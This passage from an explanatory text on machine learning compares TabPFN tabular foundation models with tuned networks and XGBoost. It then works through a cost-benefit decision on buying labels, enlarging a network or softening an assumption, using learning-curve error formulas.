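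Prior Labs then changed its generator, partly to produce more realistic grouped tables. The resulting model, TabPFN-3.5, ranks first overall on the same benchmark and matches the best rivals on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned conventional networks still lead on the grouped, time-ordered and large tables when the benchmark includes its biggest datasets. TabPFN-3.5 also has about four times as many weights as the previous version and a new way of encoding the inputs, so the new generator may not explain all of the improvement.

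Separate tests on medical records show a similar pattern. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On two collections of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 trailed by about 0.03, well outside the uncertainty. A pretrained prior is therefore worth trying first on a small table, but on a large one it needs to be compared with a tuned alternative.

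### A worked decision

Learner A from the section on learning curves has an error of 0.10 + 0.10·(1,000/n)^(1/2), which is 0.1125 with its current 64,000 examples. Suppose the system handles a million cases a year, each mistake costs $1 and a new label costs 5 cents. Cutting the error by one percentage point then saves $10,000 a year.

According to the formula, one more label at 64,000 examples saves about 9.8 cents in the first year. At 100,000 examples it saves 5 cents, the price of a label, so the best purchase is 36,000 labels. Even unlimited free labels would save only $12,500.

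The table compares this purchase with three others. The costs of the last two are illustrative. The figures in the last row rest on the assumption that softening a false restriction removes the error floor but doubles the estimation error, because the learner has more rules to choose from.

| Option | Cost | New error | Saving in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 more labels | $1,800 | 0.110 | $2,500 |
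| 576,000 more labels | $28,800 | 0.104 | $8,500 |
| A network four times as large, if its size causes the floor | $3,000 | 0.0625 | $50,000 |
| A softened assumption, if a false restriction causes the floor | $8,000 | 0.025 | $87,500 |

Nobody yet knows what causes the floor. The larger network is worth trying if there is more than a 6 per cent chance that size is the cause, and the softened assumption is worth trying if there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that a restriction is the cause.

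The error floor might come entirely from wrong labels, in which case neither more data nor a different assumption would help. A $50 check should come first, in which a second person independently labels 1,000 of the examples. If each labeller got 10 per cent of yes/no labels wrong at random, the two would disagree on 18 per cent of cases, and 1,000 examples are enough to measure that rate to within a few points. If they almost always agree, wrong labels are unlikely to be the cause, unless both labellers make the same mistakes.

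The larger network is the next thing to try because it takes less work than the redesign. If its error stays near 0.11, network size was not the cause, and the softened assumption is the next thing to test.

The large purchase of labels should wait until the assumption is settled, because the best number to buy depends on it. If softening the assumption works as supposed, each new label reduces the error twice as much as before. The best total then rises from 100,000 examples to about 159,000, and the 95,000 more labels needed to reach it cost about $4,700 and save $9,100.

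Learner B, whose error is 0.30·(1,000/n)^(1/4), calls for the opposite order. Its curve shows no sign of a floor, and at the same prices the best training set size is about 350,000 examples. The additional labels would cost about $14,000 and save about $37,000 in the first year. Because that size is more than five times the largest one measured, it is safer to buy in batches. The formula predicts an error of 0.089 at 128,000 examples. If the measured error is clearly higher, the curve has begun to flatten, and the buyer should refit it before paying for the next batch.
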